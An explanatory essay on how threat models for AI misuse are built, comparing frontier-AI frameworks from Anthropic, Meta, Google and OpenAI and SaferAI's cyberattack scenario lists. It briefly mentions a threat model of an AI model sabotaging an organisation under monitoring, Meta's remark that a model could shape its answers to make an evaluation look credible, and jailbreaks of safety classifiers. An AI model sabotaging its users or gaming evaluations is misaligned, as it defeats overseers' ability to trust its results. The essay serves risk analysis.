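# Threat models for AI misuse: how they are built and how they record uncertainty

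## What a threat model is and how the practice reached AI

A threat model is a written account of who might abuse a system, by what steps, with what harm, and how likely that is. Software engineers began writing threat models systematically in the late 1990s to find a product's weak points before attackers did. AI developers have since adopted the practice. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, more than a dozen of them published frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and manage the most severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these frameworks describe a structured exercise for finding such risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

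The vocabulary comes partly from computer security and partly from risk analysis, and the two fields use it slightly differently. An ordinary online shop is enough to show what the terms mean.

### The terms, in an online shop

*Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, by Sindre and Opdahl of Norwegian universities, uses an online shop as an example. Customers register, browse and pay by card. An employee, called the operator, runs the site and can log in from home with full control over it, and a crook wants to get the customers' card numbers.

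A hazard is a source of possible harm. The operator's account is a hazard because it is powerful and people can reach it from outside, though it does no harm by itself. The harm is the damage done when customers lose money and the shop loses their trust. The crook is the threat actor, whom an analyst describes by skill, resources and intent. A misuse pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from the actor to the harm. Here the crook tricks the operator into giving up the password, logs in, copies the card numbers and sells them. The pathway becomes a concrete scenario once the analyst has named a type of actor, a target, a method and a harm.

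"Threat" has several meanings. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, used it for any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a scholarly association, defines it more narrowly for attacks, as a stated or inferred intention to carry one out. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security specialists use the word for the attacker. Below, "threat" means the possibility that somebody deliberately turns a hazard into harm, and "threat actor" means that person.

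The crook used to write clumsy messages, which the operator deleted. With an AI model's help, the messages read like notes from the shop's bank. This is an example of uplift, the increase in what an actor can achieve with an AI system compared with the same actor without it. Baseline risk is the estimated risk to the shop when crooks make little or no use of AI.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what exists without it, and the figure means little until the analyst states what "without it" includes. Suppose free chatbots already write messages as good as the new model's. The new model then adds almost no risk to the shop compared with a world that has those chatbots, though it may add a good deal compared with early 2023. Developers have chosen different comparison points. In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial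 assessments, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft compared a model with currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models.

Both kinds of baseline have problems. A fixed date gives a stable standard, but it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. A moving comparison allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which small increases add up. For example, if burglars break into 10 of every 1,000 shops each year and ten successive models each raise that number by one, the rate doubles even though each release adds little.

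### From attack trees to four questions

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed drawing an attack as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. For the shop, the root is "get the card numbers". An attacker could do this by intercepting the customers' traffic or by logging in as the operator, so an OR joins these branches. Logging in requires both the password and a way to reach the login page, so an AND joins those two steps. An analyst who estimates the cost of every step can then calculate the cost of the whole attack by taking the cheapest branch at each OR and adding up the branches at each AND.

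Schneier applied this to a safe. The cheapest way to open it without special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to make threats is then cheaper than bribery. The analysis also depends on who the attacker is. Bored graduate students will not usually resort to bribery or blackmail, so a defender who worries only about them can ignore those branches, but organised crime might use them.

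In the same year Kohnfelder and Garg gave Microsoft's product teams a checklist. Their paper appeared in an internal journal and stayed out of public view for over a decade, as Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* recounts. The acronym STRIDE covers six kinds of threat, and the shop faces all of them:

- Spoofing: the crook logs in under the operator's name.
- Tampering: the crook changes the prices in the database.
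- Repudiation: a customer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no record to prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: the crook reads the card numbers.
- Denial of service: the crook floods the site until nobody can buy anything.
- Elevation of privilege: an ordinary customer account acquires the operator's powers.

The STRIDE categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges, so STRIDE is more useful for remembering which threats to consider than for classifying them. An attacker with one stolen operator password, for example, can carry out at least three of the six types of threat.

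Designers often describe what a program should do in "use cases", short scripts in which a user completes some task. Sindre and Opdahl adapted this format to attackers. Their "misuse case" is a script for something the program should not allow, and it ends in a loss for somebody. *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008) dates the idea to 2000. Its misuse case for a stolen operator password has fields for the attacker's profile (highly skilled, perhaps an administrator with criminal intent), the worst outcome (the attacker keeps the operator's powers and is never caught), and assumptions. One assumption is that the operator logs in over the network. If that stops being true, the attack no longer works by this route. Sindre and Opdahl also noticed that an attacker can often get a long way with a system's normal functions. Flooding the shop, for instance,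 takes little more than repeating an ordinary customer action far too many times.

Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined the procedure between 2006 and 2014 into four questions. A team at the shop might answer them like this:

1. *What are we building?* A site that takes card payments, with an operator who logs in from home.
2. *What can go wrong?* Somebody else logs in as the operator.
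3. *What are we going to do about it?* Require a second proof of identity, and store fewer card numbers.
4. *Did we do a good job?* Ask again after the next break-in attempt, or after an outside tester has had a go.

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) now prefers "working on" to "building" in the first question. He thinks "building" suggests that a team must analyse the whole product, when it can easily change only the part still in progress. He also resists rewording the third question as "how are we going to fix it?", since an organisation may reasonably accept a risk or transfer it to someone else.

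The fourth question has proved the hardest to answer. In *Threat modeling* (2020), Yskout, Heyman and colleagues drew on 20 projects that Toreon, a consultancy, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. A project took about 69 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 32. Much of the work happened in whiteboard sessions, and the result depended heavily on the participants' experience. The field had no validated measure of a good threat model, and Yskout and colleagues placed it on the lowest of five levels of maturity. Twenty projects from one firm are limited evidence about a whole discipline, but two systematic literature reviews had already found that validation was weak, and one of them found definitions that were "numerous" and perhaps incompatible. AI developers were borrowing a useful practice that had no settled way to check its results.

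### The AI system as target and as tool

All of these methods deal with attacks on the software, and people who secure AI systems still use "threat model" in that sense. If the shop installs a chatbot to answer customers, an attacker might get it to reveal other people's orders or corrupt the data it learns from. The STRIDE categories fit these attacks fairly well.

In the second use of the term, the AI system is the attacker's tool. The Frontier Model Forum defines threat modelling as a systematic process for anticipating "how various threat actors might leverage frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and for mapping the pathways to those outcomes. It traces the practice to cybersecurity and national security. Under this definition, the crook's AI-written message to the operator is the threat, even though nobody has attacked the company that made the model. From here on, "threat model"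 has this second meaning. The two uses can overlap, because a crook may have to defeat a model's safeguards, the measures that make misuse harder to carry out or easier to detect, before the model is any help against the shop.

An analyst can know less when the system is an attacker's tool than when it is the target. The shop's engineers can read their own code and close the hole. The developer of a general-purpose model sees, at most, a request for a polite message in the style of a bank, which plenty of honest people might also make. It doesn't see the operator, the password or the cards. More of the threat model therefore consists of judgements, which are reasoned estimates that go beyond what anyone has measured, and assumptions, which the analyst relies on without having established them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about pathways to extreme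 harm, and that the numbers they do give often come from expert consultation and not from historical data.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Nuclear engineers had to reason about rare disasters with thin data long before AI developers did, and the definition of risk most useful here grew up around their work. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer takes the form of a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

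R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it does. For the shop, one entry in the list might describe the stolen operator password, and another an afternoon of mass fake registrations. Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard as the list of scenarios and their damage, without the probabilities. Their example of a hazard is the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one because the ship is a safeguard.

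They objected to the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". For the shop, a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million give the same product, but the owner could absorb the $1,000 loss, while a $1 million loss would close the business. This distinction matters for threat models because the scenarios that worry analysts most are improbable and very severe, and a single average hides both facts.

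The definition has an obvious weakness: no list of scenarios is ever complete, and a critic may worry about the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick acknowledged this and proposed adding a line to the list, "other", with its own probability. The analyst then has to ask what evidence bears on that number. They added that the alternatives to building a reactor also need a risk analysis, which will be just as incomplete. Both replies seem right, but they help less when someone is looking for the gap. A crook might well choose a place because the inspectors forgot it, whereas a pipe does not break there for that reason.

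A probability alone also doesn't show how much knowledge supports it. Two analysts may both put the chance of a break-in at 5%, one after studying hundreds of similar shops and the other on a hunch. The second analyst's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and better evidence could reduce it. The Society for Risk Analysis lists Kaplan and Garrick's triplet as one accepted way of describing risk. Another on its list consists of the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge that supports both, with a judgement of how strong that knowledge is.

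Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They divide risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihood and severity to those steps. Threat modelling is the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary intends the harm, though Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that some standards bodies also use the term for threats without an adversary. The narrower definition is useful because intent affects how likelihood should be estimated. Attackers learn, so a scammer whose first hundred messages fail will write the next one differently. An analyst who treats each attempt as an independent draw with the same odds will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

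### Capability scores and safety cases

Much of what developers publish about misuse is capability scores, which measure how well a model performs on a set of test tasks. Suppose a model passes 90% of a test of persuasive writing. Nobody can tell from that score whether any criminal would choose the model, whether the operator would believe the message, whether a second proof of identity would stop the login, or how many card numbers the account would expose. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the score provides none of the three parts of a triplet, though it may help estimate one of them.

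Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be an estimate of harm and its likelihood. Most of them work at SaferAI, a group that builds risk models, so they have a stake in the argument. But it does not depend on their authority, because a percentage of tasks passed measures neither harm nor its likelihood. The score can also be an imperfect measure of the capability itself, since a single test may reflect several abilities at once. Many developers' frameworks allow for the gap between capability and harm by setting capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company has committed to further assessment or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that crossing one does not guarantee harm. A very low score can be more conclusive than a high one, since a model that cannot help with a step gives no uplift there, provided the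 testers elicited its full ability.

A capability test measures the AI model, while a threat model describes the world around it and gives testers a reason to measure one ability rather than another. Touzet and colleagues complain that without a threat model, analysts tend to quantify whatever they happen to have measurements for.

A safety case is easier to confuse with a threat model, because both are long documents full of scenarios and evidence. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The shop's safety case might open with the claim that the site is safe enough to take card payments, then split that into smaller claims, such as that only the operator can use the operator's account, and offer evidence for each. The writer looks for the smallest set of evidence that would make the main claim credible, whereas a threat modeller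 starts from the attacker and looks for every route worth worrying about. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases often replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. That is reasonable in an argument, but it makes the document a poor description of how things go wrong.

Touzet and colleagues also take up an older criticism of safety cases by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that people trying to prove a system safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. This criticism applies less to a careful safety case, which lists its own "defeaters", the conditions under which its argument would fail. Looking for defeaters is close to what a threat modeller does. Touzet and colleagues accept this and treat safety cases and threat models as complementary. If a safety case includes the claim that the developer has identified all the key hazards, the threat model is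 part of the evidence for that claim, and a pathway missing from the threat model leaves the argument for safety incomplete.

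## What a published threat model for a powerful AI system contains

AI developers publish their threat models inside longer documents, and each company organizes them differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is the easiest to analyze because it discusses every threat under nearly the same headings. It is the first report of its kind under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, which mostly reports test results. The *Risk Report* covers the whole company, including models that only its employees use, and weighs test results against safeguards to reach an overall rating. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

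Two of the four threat models concern weapons and are clearly about misuse. The third covers automated research and development (R&D), in which AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power, whether people direct the AI systems or the systems pursue dangerous goals of their own. The fourth covers sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it. This threat model involves no human attacker, so only its format is relevant here.

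| Threat | Who could cause it | What the rating mainly rests on | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Safeguards on the stronger models, limited ability in the weaker ones | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Moderately resourced actors, such as teams with expert backing | Limited ability | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
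| Automated R&D | For example an authoritarian state, or AI systems with dangerous goals | Limited ability | "Very low" |
| Sabotage | The AI model itself | Evidence about the model's goals, limited ability, monitoring | "Very low but not negligible" |

### From the threat to its likelihood

Anthropic uses one heading, "The threat", to cover both what might happen and who might do it. Much of the difference between the two weapons threat models is in who the actors are. For known weapons, they are people with modest resources, whose motives may never be known. For novel weapons, they are better-funded programmes, and the company cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that some operate in secret. It will also consider smaller groups if AI becomes capable enough to make them plausible actors.

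The next heading, "Role of AI", is about uplift. A capable enough model could raise novices to the level of experts in producing known weapons, well beyond what the public internet offers. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the model's role to that of a team of world-class specialists helping on a large project. This second description has no clear baseline like the public internet, so a reader cannot tell how much of that help a well-funded programme could already get by hiring people.

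To indicate the size of the harm, Anthropic points to past pandemics and cites estimates that COVID-19 caused trillions of dollars in losses. It adds that the share of such damage attributable to AI is a separate question, which depends on how much the AI helped and what the attacker would have done without it. These estimates therefore indicate how bad the hazard could be, but not the marginal risk from AI. For automated R&D, Anthropic gives the stakes no unit, saying only that they "could be a multiple" of those in the other threat models.

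The threat model is least detailed on likelihood. Attacks with known chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, but Anthropic cites preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could make them materially more likely. For novel weapons, it reasons that somebody would have to attempt the work, succeed, and then release the result, deliberately or by accident. It considers each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". Schneier would have drawn these steps as branches joined by AND, with a number on each. Anthropic gives no numbers, so readers can't check how unlikely the whole sequence is or which step makes it so. On automated R&D, the company's staff had not reached a consensus on any specific likelihood.

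### How Anthropic chose its threats

Each threat model also includes a paragraph on why the threat is a priority. These paragraphs apply criteria that Anthropic lists in an appendix:

- The potential damage is high and so is its likelihood. The company sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage, which is the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms. At other times it reasons informally.
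- AI has a clear role in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create.
- The scenario survives a comparison with history. Attacks that have been rare or mild get lower priority unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Some additional factors count too, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether the threat gives so little warning that prevention has to come first.

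Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few threats produces sturdier safeguards than a thin analysis of many. The novel-weapons case is included because the size of the harm and the lack of warning outweigh its low likelihood and the absence of a precedent. Expected damage is the same "probability times consequence" that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted as a definition of risk. Using it to decide what to study seems fairly harmless, since Anthropic then describes severity and likelihood separately. The history criterion is harder to apply consistently, because there is little record of AI-assisted attacks and an analyst who wants to keep a scenario can usually find a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.

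The criteria also exclude radiological and nuclear weapons, because Anthropic thinks attackers are limited more by access to materials than by lack of knowledge, though it continues to work on nuclear risk with the US Department of Energy. It gives biological weapons priority over chemical ones, which it considers less likely to cause harm on the same scale. Cyberattacks have no section of their own, and the appendix mentions them only as something the company's threat-intelligence researchers monitor. Anthropic gives no explicit reason for this, though it remarks that defenders can protect themselves more robustly against cyberattacks than against chemical or biological attacks.

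### Models, capabilities and safeguards

A rating is hard to interpret unless the analyst names the models it covers. Anthropic groups its models by how strongly they are protected. The stronger models, including Opus 4.6, have ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, and the weaker ones have the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic believes the weaker models would add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. It could not rule out that the stronger models would give an attacker serious help, so its argument for those models depends on the safeguards.

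The capability sections consist largely of tables that compare test results with human experts or a threshold. In the automated R&D section, a score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would have ruled out that the model could match an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tests chose that threshold by judgement. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, and Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought it likely that better tools would let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The conclusion may well have been right, but it rested more on judgement than readers might expect from the tables.

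The most important safeguards against misuse with known weapons are classifiers, separate filters that screen requests and answers as they come in and block the dangerous ones. Outside hackers can earn up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the filters on one question after another, and on average more than 100 hackers were active each month. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from the filters, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. It reports that fixing the jailbreaks testers found took longer than it had hoped, and that it has put less effort into monitoring conversations after the fact because the results gave staff too little to act on.

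The case for these safeguards depends on Anthropic's stated assumption that a non-expert would need sustained help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly would be of limited use. If short exchanges turn out to help a great deal, the company has less confidence that its safeguards reduce the risk. For novel weapons, the table of mitigations lists only "ongoing capabilities monitoring", which may show when the risk is rising but does not itself lower it. Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the uses this threat model might involve, because doing so could obstruct beneficial research in the life sciences.

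The sabotage section is more detailed than either weapons section. It sets out eight pathways, and for each one Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest action would be, and whether each mitigating factor is strong, moderate or weak. The section on known weapons also has a list of eight, but these are ways for an attacker to get the model's help, such as finding a jailbreak or stealing a trusted customer's access. Anthropic leaves out what the attacker would do with that help, and one of the eight entries is just the word "redacted". It probably omits the later steps because publishing them could help attackers, but this means outsiders can check only the first part of the pathway.

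### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic assesses the remaining risk by two measures. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

If ten companies offered models that write equally convincing messages to the online shop's operator, each could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, yet the shop would still suffer all the extra fraud the ten models make possible. Absolute risk captures this fraud because it is estimated as if every company behaved like the one reporting. That estimate is still hypothetical, so a company with excellent safeguards could report low risk on both measures while careless competitors kept the real total high.

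In both weapons sections and the section on automated R&D, Anthropic rates marginal risk and then adds, in almost identical words, that it believes the rating also holds for absolute risk. This is reasonable when the rating rests on limited ability, because an attacker with access to ten weak models still has only weak models. It needs more argument when the rating rests on safeguards. If ten companies each had a known hole in their filters on one day in ten, independently of one another, at least one company would have a hole on about 65% of days (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic had earlier expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, and it knew of none in the previous six months or more. Its record was therefore better than in this example, but ten companies with that record would still give an attacker more chances than one company would.

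Some effects fall outside both measures. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help competitors build theirs sooner, perhaps without comparable safeguards. It calls this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk and does not try to include it in the ratings. It still concludes that the benefits to society of developing and releasing its AI outweigh the risks, given the good it believes it can do as a leading developer.

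### How the wording marks uncertainty

Only the rating for novel weapons mentions uncertainty. In the summary table, Anthropic also calls this an "inherently uncertain threat model" because people know less about weapons that do not yet exist, and tests of AI ability are hard to connect to them. The company had also not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most. That last gap is epistemic uncertainty that more work could reduce, so "inherently" does not describe it accurately.

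The rating "very low but not negligible" gives the size of a risk but not how certain the estimate is. In the section on known weapons, Anthropic writes that it has "significant uncertainty" about the level of risk that its stronger models pose, but the rating does not show this. The company does not know enough about the likely attackers and their skills, experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and the tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Automated R&D has the least detailed rating, "very low", although the company had no agreed likelihood and one of its tests could no longer rule the danger out.

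The bare rating is defensible only if Anthropic's judgement of the model's capabilities is right. The missing likelihood concerns what would happen once AI can automate nearly all research, and Anthropic was confident that Opus 4.6 was far from that. A risk can be very low today even if nobody can say how high it will be later. But the company admits that concrete tests were becoming harder to use for this capability judgement. Somebody who read only the summary table would think that Anthropic was unsure about one threat and sure about the rest. A second entry for the strength of the evidence, like the one the Society for Risk Analysis describes, would have prevented that.

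### The Frontier Model Forum's components

Cyberattacks, which have no section in Anthropic's report, are the subject of the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published the same month. It draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies and lists what threat modelling should include:

1. Use established security frameworks, such as STRIDE, to set out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack.
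2. State the key assumptions and variables: what tools, skills and resources an attack needs, how capable different actors are, and which weaknesses and intentions are in scope.
3. Identify scenarios, starting from the worst outcomes. Each one should specify an actor, the weakness exploited, the techniques, the stages and the estimated impact.
4. Work out how AI could contribute, and look especially for bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop attackers.
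5. Map other contributing factors with the help of data from real incidents.
6. Consider linking each threat explicitly to a capability test.
7. Keep updating the threat model, including its assumptions.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a process, whereas Anthropic's headings describe a finished document, so the two lists need not match. The Forum asks for the attack steps, which Anthropic mostly keeps out of its weapons sections. The Forum also lists assumptions separately, while Anthropic scatters them through its sections on safeguards and future plans. The Forum's list has no entry for likelihood, so a company could follow all seven items and produce detailed, alarming scenarios without estimating how likely any of them is.

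The Frontier Model Forum also compares the thresholds at which its members would take further action. Most companies use some version of two thresholds. The first is reached when a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when a model can carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each company uses its own judgement. The frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may gain less from AI but could do the most harm. They also don't settle how to count small gains shared by many people. Making each of 10,000 criminals slightly more capable might lead to more damage than making one criminal much more capable, but a threshold written for a single attacker could fail to cover it.

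### Scenarios and capability levels at other developers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* first lists catastrophic outcomes, then the threat scenarios that could bring each one about, then examples of the abilities a model would need. One outcome is large-scale loss through long-running fraud and scams. In the matching scenario, a scam operation uses AI to pick victims, write to them and move the money at far lower cost than it could without advanced AI. The abilities include running huge numbers of fake accounts with little human help. For chemical and biological weapons, the outcomes differ mainly in the actor's skill, the weapon's impact and whether the weapon is already known.

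Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. It must be plausible, with a causal pathway that testers can simulate, and it must be catastrophic. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, so slow, repairable harms go to other teams. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has nearly the same list, which the company credits in part to an earlier version of Meta's, but adds that the risk must be measurable. If no good test exists, OpenAI may place the danger in a "research category" and study it further. Under that rule, difficulty connecting a risk to tests, as Anthropic had with novel weapons, could count against tracking the risk closely.

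Meta has changed what it compares a model with when deciding whether a risk is "net new." In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, it counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. The current definition, published in April 2026 with Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. A risk can therefore count as net new even if a rival's model already poses it. OpenAI's approach has much the same effect because it compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

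Meta withholds the individual steps in its scenarios and the full set of enabling abilities while it works out how to balance transparency with security. It also acknowledges that it cannot have anticipated every scenario. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applies the framework to a single model. Before safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model could contribute materially to one of the scenarios. After safeguards, the rating fell to "moderate or lower". Meta also notes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests cannot rule this out.

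Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the model's abilities in more detail than the attack. The company identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. It has developed specific scenarios for each kind of risk, but the framework leaves them out. For instance, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe. The cyber level does not specify a type of actor.

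Google distinguishes inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, after them, and uses a different baseline for each. Its misuse levels measure harm against a world without generative AI. When deciding whether residual risk is acceptable, however, Google may consider that other public models are just as capable and less well protected. It could therefore judge that a release adds little risk even though the model crosses a critical level. Google also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

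OpenAI publishes a table whose main parts are the ability that would trigger action, the severe harm it could lead to, and the safeguards the company would then require. It does not publish the threat models behind the table, which a group of senior staff reviews and approves. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The older framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

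The newer framework gives more detail about uncertainty. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, and did so again in August 2026 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Outsiders can learn from the framework that this record exists, but not what the conditions are for any particular model.

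| Developer | What it publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Actors, likelihood in words, reasons for priority, safeguards, a rating after safeguards | Most attack steps, a section on cyberattacks, passages it marks as redacted |
| Meta | Outcomes, scenarios, examples of enabling abilities, selection criteria; for Muse Spark, ratings before and after safeguards | The steps within each scenario and the full set of enabling abilities |
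| Google | Capability levels, recommended security, rules for accepting risk | The scenarios and paths behind the levels |
| OpenAI | Selection criteria, capability thresholds, the harm linked to each, required safeguards | The threat models behind the thresholds |

Some of the gaps also arise because the documents have different purposes. Anthropic's report and Meta's report on Muse Spark assess existing models, while the frameworks set rules for future ones. This difference also makes the ratings easy to misread. Meta's "high risk" means that a model without safeguards might contribute substantially to a catastrophe, while Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" describes the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, so the same model could receive both ratings.

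## How analysts list misuse pathways and choose which to study

Analysts have to identify misuse scenarios before they can judge how likely each one is. Safety engineers have long searched for scenarios by working backward from a harm to its causes and forward from an event to its consequences. AI researchers now use both methods, along with lists of attack types and stages from computer security. The resulting lists of scenarios soon grow too long to study in full, so analysts also need rules for what to leave out.

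### Backward from a harm, forward from an event

A fault tree starts from a harm, called the top event, and branches down to its possible causes. It uses the same ORs and ANDs as Schneier's attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal instead. For a family planning a birthday party, the top event might be having no cake. The cake could burn, the dog could eat it, or a power cut could stop the oven. The cake burns only if the timer fails and the baker forgets to check it, and the dog eats it only if the kitchen door is open and the cake is within reach.

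An engineer can then read off the tree's "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. This tree has three: the power cut by itself, the failed timer with the forgetful baker, and the open door with the cake within reach. Touzet and colleagues suggest using these sets to decide which routes to quantify and block first, because they are the most direct. But the most direct route need not be the most likely, since a power cut may be much rarer than a timer failing when the baker is forgetful.

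An event tree starts from a single event, such as a baker leaving the kitchen while a party cake is in the oven, and follows what could happen next. If the timer rings, the cake is fine. If it doesn't, somebody may still smell the cake in time, and it will be overbaked but edible. If nobody does, the family can buy a cake if a bakery is still open. The party goes without a cake only if all three protections fail.

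Engineers often combine the two trees. The event tree above includes whether the timer rings, and a fault tree can explain why it might not, perhaps because the battery was flat or nobody set it. A "bow-tie" diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and shows the barriers that might stop either.

Working backward from one harm can miss other harms that share its cause, and working forward finds them only if someone thought to start from that cause. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends doing both. Assessors work forward from what a model can do to the harms that might follow, and backward from harms to the abilities that would make them possible. They can then use each search to check the other.

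### 560 combinations

Each tree describes one harm or one starting event in detail, so an analyst also needs a list of trees worth drawing. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build this list by combining types of actor, target and attack method (which they call a "vector"). Like most of Touzet's co-authors, they work at SaferAI.

For cyberattacks, they take each part from an existing classification. The actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1, amateur hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, such as finance, healthcare and transport. The methods come from a Google DeepMind study that identified seven typical kinds of attack. Together these give 560 possible combinations,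 which matches five levels of actor, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven kinds of attack (5 × 16 × 7).

A list of every combination of categories grows quickly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this approach to cyberattacks in detail. They also considered classifying attacks by the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences, but left both out because an analyst can infer the intent from the actor and the attack method, and the defences from the target. Adding three levels of defence would have produced 1,680 combinations.

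The general methodology prunes the list in two passes. Analysts first consult the historical record and remove implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then consider how AI could change each remaining case. It might make attackers more capable, let them carry out more attacks, or make possible an attack that nobody could manage before. In the cyber study, this became four rules:

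- **Historical prevalence.** Favour attacks that have been common.
- **Realism.** Remove combinations in which the actor could not realistically attack the target.
- **Expected uplift.** Keep a scenario only if AI should make a noticeable difference to the chance of success, the number of attacks, or the attacker's ability to take on better-defended targets.
- **Duplicates.** Remove scenarios that closely resemble others.

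Applying the rules also meant changing the categories. Murray and colleagues grouped the infrastructure sectors into four kinds of target with similar weak points and similar attractions for attackers. They found that the seven kinds of attack did not cover whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is often just one step. With the help of cybersecurity experts, they therefore described fuller attacks, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They matched actors with targets first, then added the methods, and revised the list over several rounds with four experts. That left nine scenarios:

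| Actor level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 (amateurs) | Organisations with money and data worth stealing | Fraud through deceptive messages |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | The same | Breaking in and selling the access to other criminals |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service until it stops working |
| OC3 | A small company of this kind | Ransomware |
| OC3 | A large company of this kind | Ransomware |
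| OC4 | A small infrastructure facility | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC4 | A large infrastructure facility | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC5 (the most capable states) | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Espionage |

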